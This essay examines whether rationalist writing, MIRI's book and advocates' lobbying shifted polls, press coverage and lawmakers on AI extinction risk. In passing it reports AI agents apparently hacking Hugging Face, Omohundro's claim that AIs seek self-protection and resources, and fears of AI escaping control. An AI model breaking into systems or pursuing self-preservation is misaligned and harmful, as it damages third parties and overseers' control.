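People who had used AI were less afraid of its effect on politics. Among those who used it every week, 46 percent feared harm to politics, against 55 percent of those who never used it. YouGov's survey of extinction threats had found the opposite, with 63 percent of frequent users concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 percent of people who never used it. Perhaps regular users are more impressed by what AI might become and less worried about what it is doing now. Or the kind of person who uses AI may have changed as AI spread between the surveys.

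In Russia, where HPMOR was popular, researchers asked 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. Eighteen percent said definitely and another 41 percent said probably, as reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Older people were the most likely to agree, at 68 percent of those over 60 against 49 percent of those under 30. HPMOR's readers are presumably mostly young, so the age pattern suggests that Russians had other reasons to worry, though there are too few readers to change a national poll either way.

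### What the timing can show

ChatGPT's release, the open letters, the book, the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation all came before the high figures of September 2026, so each is a possible cause. To separate their effects, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after each event, and they rarely did.

Coxon's resignation is the best example. *Politico*'s poll began five days later, but there was no matching poll from the week before. Shor tracked salience over time and found a sharp weekly rise that fits the resignation well. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown soon after Coxon resigned, and the hacking was still in the news. If WVIA's guide is right that Coxon helped prompt Amodei's appeal, part of the appeal's effect is also due to Coxon.

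Some opinions barely moved. In late September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The summer's events may have made people think about AI more often without changing their overall opinion of it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs had worried about this sort of change in a discussion for the online magazine The Argument, fearing that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

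The polls from before and after the book came out show even less. In August 2025, YouGov asked about the most likely causes of extinction, and in early 2026 it asked about concern over technology in general. Neither survey could detect a modest change caused by the book.

Even if Less Wrong had turned all of its 2025 users from unconcerned to concerned about AI risk, a national poll would have moved by at most 1.6 points, less than half of Quinnipiac's margin of error. To raise national concern by three points, a book would have to persuade about eight million American adults who were not already worried, and very few books have that many readers. Any large effect of the outreach on public opinion must therefore have come through news reports, videos and conversations that reached people who had never read the original work.

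In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, a few alarming headlines raised people's concern about AI catastrophe. Concern fell after April 2023, which suggests that the effect fades when the headlines stop.

### From lessons to a warning

For most of its history, Yudkowsky's institute did not try to win over the public. In 2009 he feared that a fashionable cause would attract money and prestige and drown out careful work. In December 2022 Katja Grace argued in a Less Wrong essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about AI had given too little thought to slowing it down before dismissing the idea. Any serious attempt to slow it down would need support from well outside the community.

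Early in 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on a podcast about cryptocurrency and said that everyone was going to die soon. According to *Book Review*, a 2023 Less Wrong essay on the journalist David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, he was surprised that the hosts wanted to hear him out, and he also seemed surprised by how popular the episode was. He gave more interviews, and in late March he wrote an article for *Time* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

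The essay applies one of Yudkowsky's own rules to him. If surprise is a sign of a poor hypothesis, then his surprise means he had a poor picture of the public. The criticism is fair, and the 2015 Monmouth poll supports it. The podcast is weaker evidence, since people who listen to long interviews about cryptocurrency are not typical of the public.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. That May it published a communications strategy aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. The institute promised to state its views without toning them down to seem more reasonable.

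In 2009, Yudkowsky imagined a course in which the teacher could not even hint at the conclusion. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the opposite approach in September 2025 with a book that stated its conclusion in the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote it for people who had read none of the Sequences, and readers didn't have to learn Bayes's theorem first.

The bestseller got a mixed reception. The economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it, while *New Scientist* ran a review under a headline denying that AI was going to kill us all. The clearest sign of the book's influence is that, according to Mowshowitz, it led Greg Casar, a member of Congress, to take the danger seriously. A poll would not detect that change, though one legislator may matter more than many thousands of other readers.

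MIRI's decision to address the public directly also suggests that the essays were not improving the public's reasoning fast enough. The people who knew the earlier plan best had stopped relying on it. But they also believed that very little time was left, so they might have given up a slow method even if it was working.

### A patient conversation in place of an essay

The Less Wrong essay on *How Minds Change* opens by calling the rationalist community a failure, then partly qualifies that judgment. According to the essay, the community had attracted remarkable people and a great deal of money but had not achieved the aims of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. People outside it seemed no saner, and interest in advanced AI had helped create OpenAI, which many of Yudkowsky's followers regarded as a disaster.

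The author attributes this to selection. Yudkowsky's dense writing attracted very clever, curious people who could tolerate strange ideas, and few others. Once they had found each other, some members came to think that talking to outsiders was pointless. The author had met a career adviser who assumed that the important AI researchers either knew the arguments already or would never listen. Less Wrong's own censuses support the first part of this account, since respondents kept coming from the same narrow group.

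McRaney had also started out in 2009 by blogging about how people fool themselves, and he too doubted that anyone could talk them out of it. He changed his mind after learning about Charlie Veitch, a well-known believer in the theory that the American government planned the 11 September 2001 attacks. A BBC programme took Veitch and several other believers to meet experts in demolition and aviation. The others dismissed everything they heard, but Veitch accepted that he had been wrong, and his friends turned on him.

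Veitch and the others had all seen the same evidence. McRaney concluded that Veitch was able to change his mind because he had already begun making friends in a different circle. Yudkowsky called this a "line of retreat", a way to give up a belief without losing everything that depends on it. An essay that describes a line of retreat can't give readers a new circle of friends like Veitch's.

McRaney describes several groups of activists who separately arrived at much the same technique, in which the persuader mostly asks questions and lets the other person do the arguing. The persuader first puts the person at ease and asks permission to explore their reasoning. The persuader then asks how sure the person is of the belief, often on a scale from one to ten, and why the number isn't higher or lower. Finally, the persuader repeats the reasons back until the person agrees with the summary.

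The essay's author hoped that this would favour the truth, because someone who listens properly risks being persuaded in turn. Commenters reasonably objected that missionaries have long used similar methods. One pointed to the Jehovah's Witnesses, who go door to door and often say they are willing to change their own minds. If religions with incompatible teachings can all win converts this way, a successful conversation doesn't show that the belief is true. It can also persuade someone without making them a better reasoner, as a frightening headline can.

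### The canvassing experiments

The best evidence for the method comes from a Miami study of what activists call deep canvassing, which the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in *Science* in 2016. Canvassers talked with some voters at their doors for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead. The 501 voters in the study later answered surveys that seemed unconnected with the visit.

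Voters who had the conversation about prejudice felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect lasted at least three months. In an account quoted in the Less Wrong essay, McRaney compares this with the change in American attitudes to gay people between 1998 and 2012. He also says that one opponent in ten changed their views by an average of 10 points. That can't be the whole effect, since a 10-point change in one person out of ten would move the average by only one point.

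In 2014, *Science* published a study of canvassing on gay marriage that reported striking results. The journal retracted it in 2015, after Broockman and Kalla found signs that one of its authors had made up the data. Their own experiment was a new test, so the earlier fraud doesn't count against it.

In 2020 they reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. Conversations in which both sides shared personal stories without judgement again reduced prejudice, this time for at least four months. But the effect on attitudes to immigrants was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Conversations that used arguments alone had no detectable effect.

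That last result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with arguments, but it may not apply to AI. The canvassers were trying to reduce dislike of a group of people, and a memory of being judged unfairly helps with that. People have no comparable memory of being outwitted by a superhuman machine. They also have less at stake in their opinions on AI, or did before the political parties began to take sides, so plain arguments might work better than they did on immigration.

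The essay describes its author trying the method on a few researchers who were building more capable AI. The results were mixed, but at least one researcher was grateful for the time to think and ended up mostly agreeing. The researchers weren't chosen at random, and there was no comparison group.

Even if the method worked as well as the most optimistic reading of the Miami result suggests, it would be hard to scale. If one conversation in ten changed someone's mind about AI, persuading eight million people would take 80 million conversations. At ten minutes each, those would occupy more than 6,000 people full time for a year, not counting the time spent walking between doors. CFAR's workshops had faced a similar limit.

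### Who carried the argument to the public?

The best argument for an indirect effect is based on how people reacted to the attack on Hugging Face. Many saw it as a sign that humans might lose control of AI, though they could have seen it as an ordinary security failure. Yudkowsky and the people around him had spent more than twenty years explaining why a capable machine might do something its makers never wanted, and by the time of the attack there were people in senior jobs who could repeat that explanation.

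Some of those people were drawn in by the early writing and later spoke to a much larger audience. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and went on to help found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023. Soares left a career in software to join MIRI after discovering Less Wrong. Scott Alexander, who started out on Less Wrong, helped write *AI 2027*, which reached millions of people.

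Some prominent warnings about AI came from outside the rationalist community. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and warned that machines might escape human control. His field developed independently of Less Wrong, and he probably did more than any rationalist to make the warning respectable. The central idea, an intelligence explosion, also predates the community, since I. J. Good described it in 1965.

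Coxon is the hardest case to judge, because his phrase "self-improving superintelligence" doesn't show where he learned it. It joins two ideas that Yudkowsky did a great deal to spread, but by 2026 anyone working at OpenAI or Anthropic would have heard both from colleagues, and company leaders used the same language.

If friends in the rationalist community first persuaded Coxon that AI was dangerous, they would deserve some credit for his resignation. They would deserve less if he would have later reached the same view from the same incidents inside the companies, or if another researcher would have resigned and drawn the same attention. The lessons in reasoning would deserve a share of the credit only if they had changed how he judged the evidence.

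The public had a simpler reason to listen to him. He had worked at two of the leading companies and quit to say that they were gambling with people's lives. People could find that alarming without following a long argument. Most people judge a distant danger partly by who is worried about it and what that person has to lose by speaking, which is sensible when they can't check the evidence themselves. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning for two decades but had never worked at one of these companies.

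## Did it change how governments and the press received AI risk?

Persuading one person can matter a great deal if that person advises a prime minister or sits on a Senate committee, even though it makes no difference to a national poll. Officials came across the ideas of Yudkowsky's circle by reading a book or a blog, hiring staff who already held these views, or agreeing to meet a campaigner. Journalists usually came across them through the unusual people who held them, and often wrote about those people instead of the ideas.

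### Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He had been writing about machines smarter than people since the 1990s, so he didn't get the subject from Yudkowsky, but he took a good deal of the book from him. He follows Yudkowsky in a diagram that puts a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence, and in a scenario where an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and persuades someone to mix what they send back, which gives it microscopic machines. He also discusses at length "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

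Bostrom added careful definitions, academic references and the name of Oxford University Press. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, credits him with bringing the fear of extinction from rationalist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list. In its plan for 2014, MIRI had already left most public outreach to Bostrom's institute, to the Future of Life Institute and to a few other academics, while it concentrated on mathematics.

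The argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon reached officials, but with little result. Bostrom spoke to diplomats at a United Nations event in October 2015. Elon Musk, who had recommended the book in 2014, told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it early. No state passed a law against that risk in response. The book is direct advocacy, since readers can follow its case without training in probability. Bostrom's university post probably helped it more with officials than any lesson from the Sequences did.

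### What Dominic Cummings took from the blogs

Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson from July 2019 to November 2020, read rationalist blogs for years. In March 2021 he thanked the blogger Jacob Falkovich on Twitter for "Seeing the Smoke", a post about the coronavirus. *Monastery and Throne*, by Falkovich and Speyer, quotes him as saying that this post and one by Scott Alexander on 2 March 2020 had "helped me and some others" in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong".

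Falkovich took his title from a 1968 experiment, which UnHerd describes. Researchers pumped smoke under the door of a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone investigated 75 percent of the time, but when two actors in the room ignored the smoke, the real student ignored it too in 90 percent of cases. Falkovich argued that people were treating the virus the same way because they feared looking odd more than they feared the disease. He offered to be the first to react, so that his readers could start preparing.

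Of the known cases, this one comes closest to a lesson in reasoning reaching the top of a government. Falkovich says the post was less about the virus than about how people think. Cummings later told MPs that Western countries had "completely failed to see the smoke", so the image had stayed with him.

It is much less clear whether the post changed British policy. The dates below come mainly from Cummings's evidence to MPs (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2021), his written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), and Falkovich's own account, *Changing British Minds* (2021).

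| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Cummings asks the health secretary how well the country has prepared for a pandemic |
| Last ten days of February | The virus takes up over 90 percent of Cummings's time |
| 27 February | Falkovich publishes "Seeing the Smoke" |
| 2 March | Alexander publishes the other post that Cummings credits |
| About 12 March | Cummings starts pushing hard for a shutdown |
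| 14 March | More than 200 scientists publicly call for tougher measures |
| 18 March | Two outsiders whom Cummings had consulted join a meeting of the government's scientific advisers |
| 23 March | The government announces a full lockdown |

Cummings was already working on little besides the virus, so the posts can't have alerted him to it, but they may have convinced him that the official plan was wrong. He describes that plan as letting the infection spread until enough people were immune. But he changed his position about ten days after Alexander's post, and in that time he heard the same message from people with much better credentials.

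In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Cummings says he sent the scientific advisers' papers to an informal network of outsiders. He names four main members: the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society; the mathematician Tim Gowers; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; and Mark Warner, who ran an AI company. All four told him in March that the plan was wrong and that he should move faster. He had Hassabis and Gowers invited to the meeting on 18 March, which he says convinced him further.

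Cummings had reason to remember the outsiders favourably, because he believes that official institutions failed in 2020 and that clever people from elsewhere saw the truth first. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023), a post on a University of Edinburgh website, highlights his claim that Imperial College's epidemic modelling barely influenced the decision to lock down. He credits himself and the people he had recruited instead. His tweet thanking Falkovich also came a year after the events. It is good evidence that he found Falkovich's post helpful, but weak evidence that Britain would have locked down later without it.

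Falkovich doubts it too. He wrote the post in four hours, and when he heard of its influence, his second thought was that he would have written a better one if he had known who would read it. In *Changing British Minds* he admits that in late February he knew of no better policy than to shut everything down and take time to think. A year later he was still unsure whether the March lockdown had been good for the country.

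He also describes a model, borrowed from Zvi Mowshowitz, of how such ideas normally spread. A few people work something out, a larger group checks and explains it, a still larger group adopts it, and officials act once it looks like an emerging consensus. Cummings could skip those stages because he read the blogs himself, so his response is a poor guide to what other officials would do. In March 2019 he had also written about the danger of a pandemic, which made him quick to accept a warning about one.

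### Cummings and AI

On AI, Cummings drew on a direct argument about its risks. His blog post *On the referendum #31*, written before he entered government, deals partly with the safety of nuclear weapons and of AI as capable as people. It opens with quotations, including one from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that rational systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, and will do harm unless their designers prevent it. Omohundro advised MIRI, and Bostrom later developed the same idea in his book.

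In January 2020 Cummings advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street and quoted Yudkowsky near the top of the advertisement. The quotation was about why capable people see no point in joining a government, not about AI. Some years later, in the newsletter *Snippets 10*, he put AI under the heading "summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had made famous. The New Statesman placed his whole political project in what it called the "rationalist right". He plainly knew the arguments about AI and liked the writers who made them.

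Cummings left office two years before ChatGPT came out, and the British government did little about the risk of extinction from AI while he was there. In The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023), one of his recruits recalls that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, who thought they were closer to superintelligence than the public knew. Some of the researchers were frightened. Cummings may have hired people who were willing to listen, but on this account they became alarmed by talking to the researchers.

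### Advisers in Washington and London

Effective altruist donors took a more organised approach to officials. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological threats. Politico later reported that RAND staff helped write parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share the results of safety tests.

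A congressional office rarely has anyone who knows much about AI. A fellow paid by outside donors can explain a bill, suggest a witness or draft a question at no cost to the office. The donors were paying to put knowledgeable people in congressional offices, and some of those people had read Less Wrong or had friends who did. The officials got no training in how to think about evidence, and didn't need it to use the fellows' help.

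It is hard to tell how much difference these advisers made. Biden's staff had many other reasons to act, with ChatGPT in the news and company leaders visiting the White House. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after a Camp David screening of a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

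The British government moved faster. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. He then set up a taskforce on AI safety under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI". In November, Sunak held an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to a House of Commons transcript, Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, told a parliamentary committee that it was held then and focused on safety because of the state of the technology, and he pointed to the power of systems such as GPT-4.

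Clifford was giving MPs the government's public case, which was unlikely to mention a blog. The new systems explain why the summit took place in 2023 rather than 2015, but they don't fully explain why it was about losing control of machines when other governments were talking mostly about bias, privacy and jobs. That also depended on whom Sunak and his advisers knew. Hassabis and the founders of Anthropic had taken this danger seriously for years, and they had moved in the same small circle as Yudkowsky when few others would discuss it.

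### A congressman reads the book

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the clearest known case of a legislator persuaded by MIRI's own writing. thezvi reports that Casar came to believe in the risk of extinction directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that this prepared him to react when the summer's hacking came to light. The report is second-hand and comes from a writer who has long wanted Yudkowsky's methods to work.

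On 15 September 2026, Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised. He called on the United States to give up the race for more powerful AI because "no one can win" it, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*. The following week, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human input. The bill would also prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

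The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This closely resembles Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The drafters may have taken the phrase from one of the many later documents that repeat it, but the vocabulary came from this small group of writers.

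Casar presents the issue differently from Yudkowsky. He says publicly that a few billionaires are gambling with people's jobs, freedom and lives, and he compares the AI race to the Cold War nuclear arms race. He warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as of rogue machines. A progressive politician would naturally put it this way, and Casar may have taken the conclusion from the book without much of the reasoning behind it.

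The word "superintelligence" is more widely used than understood. The day before Casar and Sanders introduced their bill, Trump promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology. He said American government documents would now call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

### Soares and the open door

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In the autumn of 2026 he went to Washington to meet one member of the House. He told the magazine Intelligencer, in remarks that thezvi reprints, that about six members came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions". They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do. He thought it was the first time they had asked.

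Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, saw the same change. About four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, her volunteers visited their representatives, and she told the podcast host Liron Shapira that the difference in how the offices received them was "wild". Shapira, who had been on calls to congressional staff himself, says that a few weeks earlier a staff member had ruled out a treaty on AI and asked whether he was going to talk about "the face huggers", apparently meaning Hugging Face. After the resignation, he says, staff asked him how much money the government's AI safety institute should get.

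These accounts rely on the memories of campaigners, who have a motive to report progress. But Soares, Elmore and Shapira made much the same case before and after the events, so a better argument can't explain the change. The events gave officials a reason to listen to people they had been putting off.

Other campaigners had been meeting lawmakers for longer. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* appeared on Less Wrong in May 2025, and a sequel, *what we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, reports that the number of meetings has since doubled. A person can hold 140 such meetings in a couple of years, and a legislature has only a few hundred members, so direct advocacy is practical with lawmakers, as it never was with the whole public.

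### Would the incidents have been enough?

Any government would have responded in some way to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, investigated OpenAI and Anthropic. A private group sued. Officials didn't need a theory of superintelligence to act, because breaking into another company's computers was already illegal.

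Shapira's experience suggests that the attack alone did little to make Congress think about extinction, since the news was already several weeks old when the staff member talked about face huggers. Coxon's resignation made the difference. It was one person's statement, which people who already believed in the danger then spread and explained. Talking Points Memo, citing a newspaper profile, says that Coxon spent his formative years in rationalist circles in London. If that is right, the rationalist community had some part in the event that changed Congress's mind, although two AI companies had since given him first-hand reasons to worry.

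A hacking incident leads naturally to calls for better security and stricter liability. The larger proposals, such as a ban on superintelligence, also needed someone to explain why the next systems might do much worse and why nobody could then stop them. By 2026, many people in Washington could explain that.

Witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that autumn included the head of METR, which tests how capable AI systems are, the head of a company that looks for deception in them, and a co-author of *AI 2027*. An observer whose notes thezvi reprints was surprised by how much the senators knew. Most of them understood the word "misalignment", which means that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. The senators reasoned that if companies can't fully control today's models, and those models build the next ones, people soon won't know what they have built. One asked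 whether Congress should make AI self-improvement illegal.

The observer was delighted and may have been generous. But if his account is accurate, the senators followed the main argument in a few steps, which counts against Yudkowsky's view that newcomers need a very long explanation. They did have a real example, which Yudkowsky could not offer in 2009.

When lawmakers explain their positions on AI in public, they mostly cite scientists and company insiders. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that after the head of AI at Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked how many more engineers at the leading companies would have to warn about the consequences before Congress acted. Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. These speeches show whom lawmakers expect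 voters to trust, but they probably understate the effect of the book and the briefings, because politicians prefer to quote a Nobel laureate like Hinton.

### How the press saw the community

For years the press treated Yudkowsky's circle as a curiosity. Vice wrote that his Harry Potter story had a "sprawling, cult-like international fanbase". In 2014 Slate wrote about a thought experiment from Less Wrong in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it, and called it the most terrifying of all time. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the idea on the site, which made it far more interesting to reporters. Readers of articles like these learned that some clever people held alarming beliefs about AI, but got little reason to think the beliefs might be true.

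A White House press briefing in March 2023 shows how AI risk sounded to political reporters. One of them quoted Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which said that everyone on Earth would die if AI development went on. People in the room laughed when the reporter asked the press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

By the time MIRI's book came out in 2025, some outlets were discussing the claim on its merits. The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* interviewed Soares about his argument that the leading companies are on course to build machines smarter than any human, which would probably end humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credits Soares with making Yudkowsky's "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity" manageable for a general reader. The reviewer set aside opinions of Yudkowsky as a person to discuss the book.

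After the summer of 2026, the left argued partly about whether the alarm served the companies, a question that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Less Wrong. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which alarming headlines left people just as worried about present harms, are evidence against such a distraction, at least among ordinary readers. Editors and legislators have less time and may have to choose which harms to address. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that the left should not dismiss the danger as industry advertising.

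### Josh Marshall's doubt

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, writes on the site that he lacks the background to judge AI for himself, so he tries to find people who are knowledgeable and honest. He found that many of those raising the alarm were rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists. He considers the popular versions of these philosophies "absurd and nonsensical" and says their prominence "gives me a lot of pause", but adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine. In a second essay on the site, he notes that the same people are everywhere among those building AI as well as those warning about it.

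Odd supporters don't make an argument weaker, but Marshall's doubt is still reasonable for someone who has to rely on other people's judgement, because it matters whether those people reached it separately. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. Alarms from ten experts who reached their views independently would multiply the odds of danger by 1,024, while alarms from ten friends who all accepted one person's argument would multiply them by about two.

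The people who warn about AI fall somewhere between those extremes. Hinton came to the subject late and from outside, and most of the AI researchers who say in surveys that extinction is a real possibility have no known link to the community. But many of the campaigners, evaluators and fellows in Washington have read the same essays, taken money from the same few donors and been to the same parties, so it would be a mistake to count each of them as a separate witness. Coxon's background in London is also relevant, because most of the people who heard him took him for an independent insider, though what he said about the companies came from working at them.

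### Did insularity and reputation hurt the message?

Transformer argues that the field of AI safety deliberately shut the public out. The field's founders believed that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem quietly, and that publicity might set off a race. Transformer concedes that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI, but holds that the silence left room for others. A network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives reports raising more than $75 million to oppose regulation, while popular anger about jobs and data centers arose without the safety movement's involvement.

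The article describes a march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. It also cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent safety experts named the field's mistakes, mainly that it relied too much on theory and was too insular. These are the opinions of a small group, but people rarely criticise their own side for such faults without some cause.

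The community's reputation seems to have hurt it in Washington. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that people in Silicon Valley think effective altruists are close to the Democratic left, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". The 2023 fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was effective altruism's best-known donor, probably did further damage. Few people outside politics and journalism have heard of rationalists or effective altruists, so their reputation is probably a small problem with the public but a larger one with the people the donors were trying to reach.

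Elmore blames Yudkowsky personally. She told Shapira that he does things "to alienate and damage the reputation of the cause", and that one photograph of him felt like a betrayal because it made her public work harder. Her more serious objection is to MIRI's hope, held for years, that its own team would build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She calls this a plan for a coup, because nobody had asked the rest of humanity. Shapira answers that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced, and that his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition was meant to respect what everyone wants.

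Elmore has the stronger argument here. Having an AI guess what people would want if they were wiser is not the same as asking them, and elected officials have good reason to distrust a group that once planned to decide the future without them. MIRI now asks governments to stop the companies, which is far easier to defend before a committee.

How much harm any of this did is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives people the same warning about AI and varies only who delivers it, for example Yudkowsky, a former OpenAI employee or a union leader. A few thousand participants would be enough to show whether his name or the word "rationalist" makes a warning less convincing. Without such a test, the critics have only their own encounters as evidence. The Pro-Human Assembly also answered part of Transformer's complaint five months after it appeared, with a list of speakers that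 included Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the head of the country's main union federation. The Future of Life Institute, which one of Yudkowsky's early readers helped to found, organised the event.

Shapira replies more broadly that Elmore asks too much of the man who laid the movement's foundation. This reply has considerable merit. For most of the 2000s hardly anyone else was paying people to think about how an advanced AI might go wrong, and respectable researchers risked ridicule if they raised the question. Other people would surely have taken it up once machines could hold a conversation, as Hinton did in 2023, but they would have started with fewer trained evaluators, no draft definitions and much less time.

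The insularity and the persistence may also have both come from caring unusually little about looking strange. Falkovich's smoke experiment suggests that most people will not respond to a danger while everyone around them ignores it, so anyone willing to spend the years from 2000 to 2014 on a problem that serious people laughed at was probably an exception. That indifference kept the work going, but became a handicap once the work depended on senators and newspaper editors.
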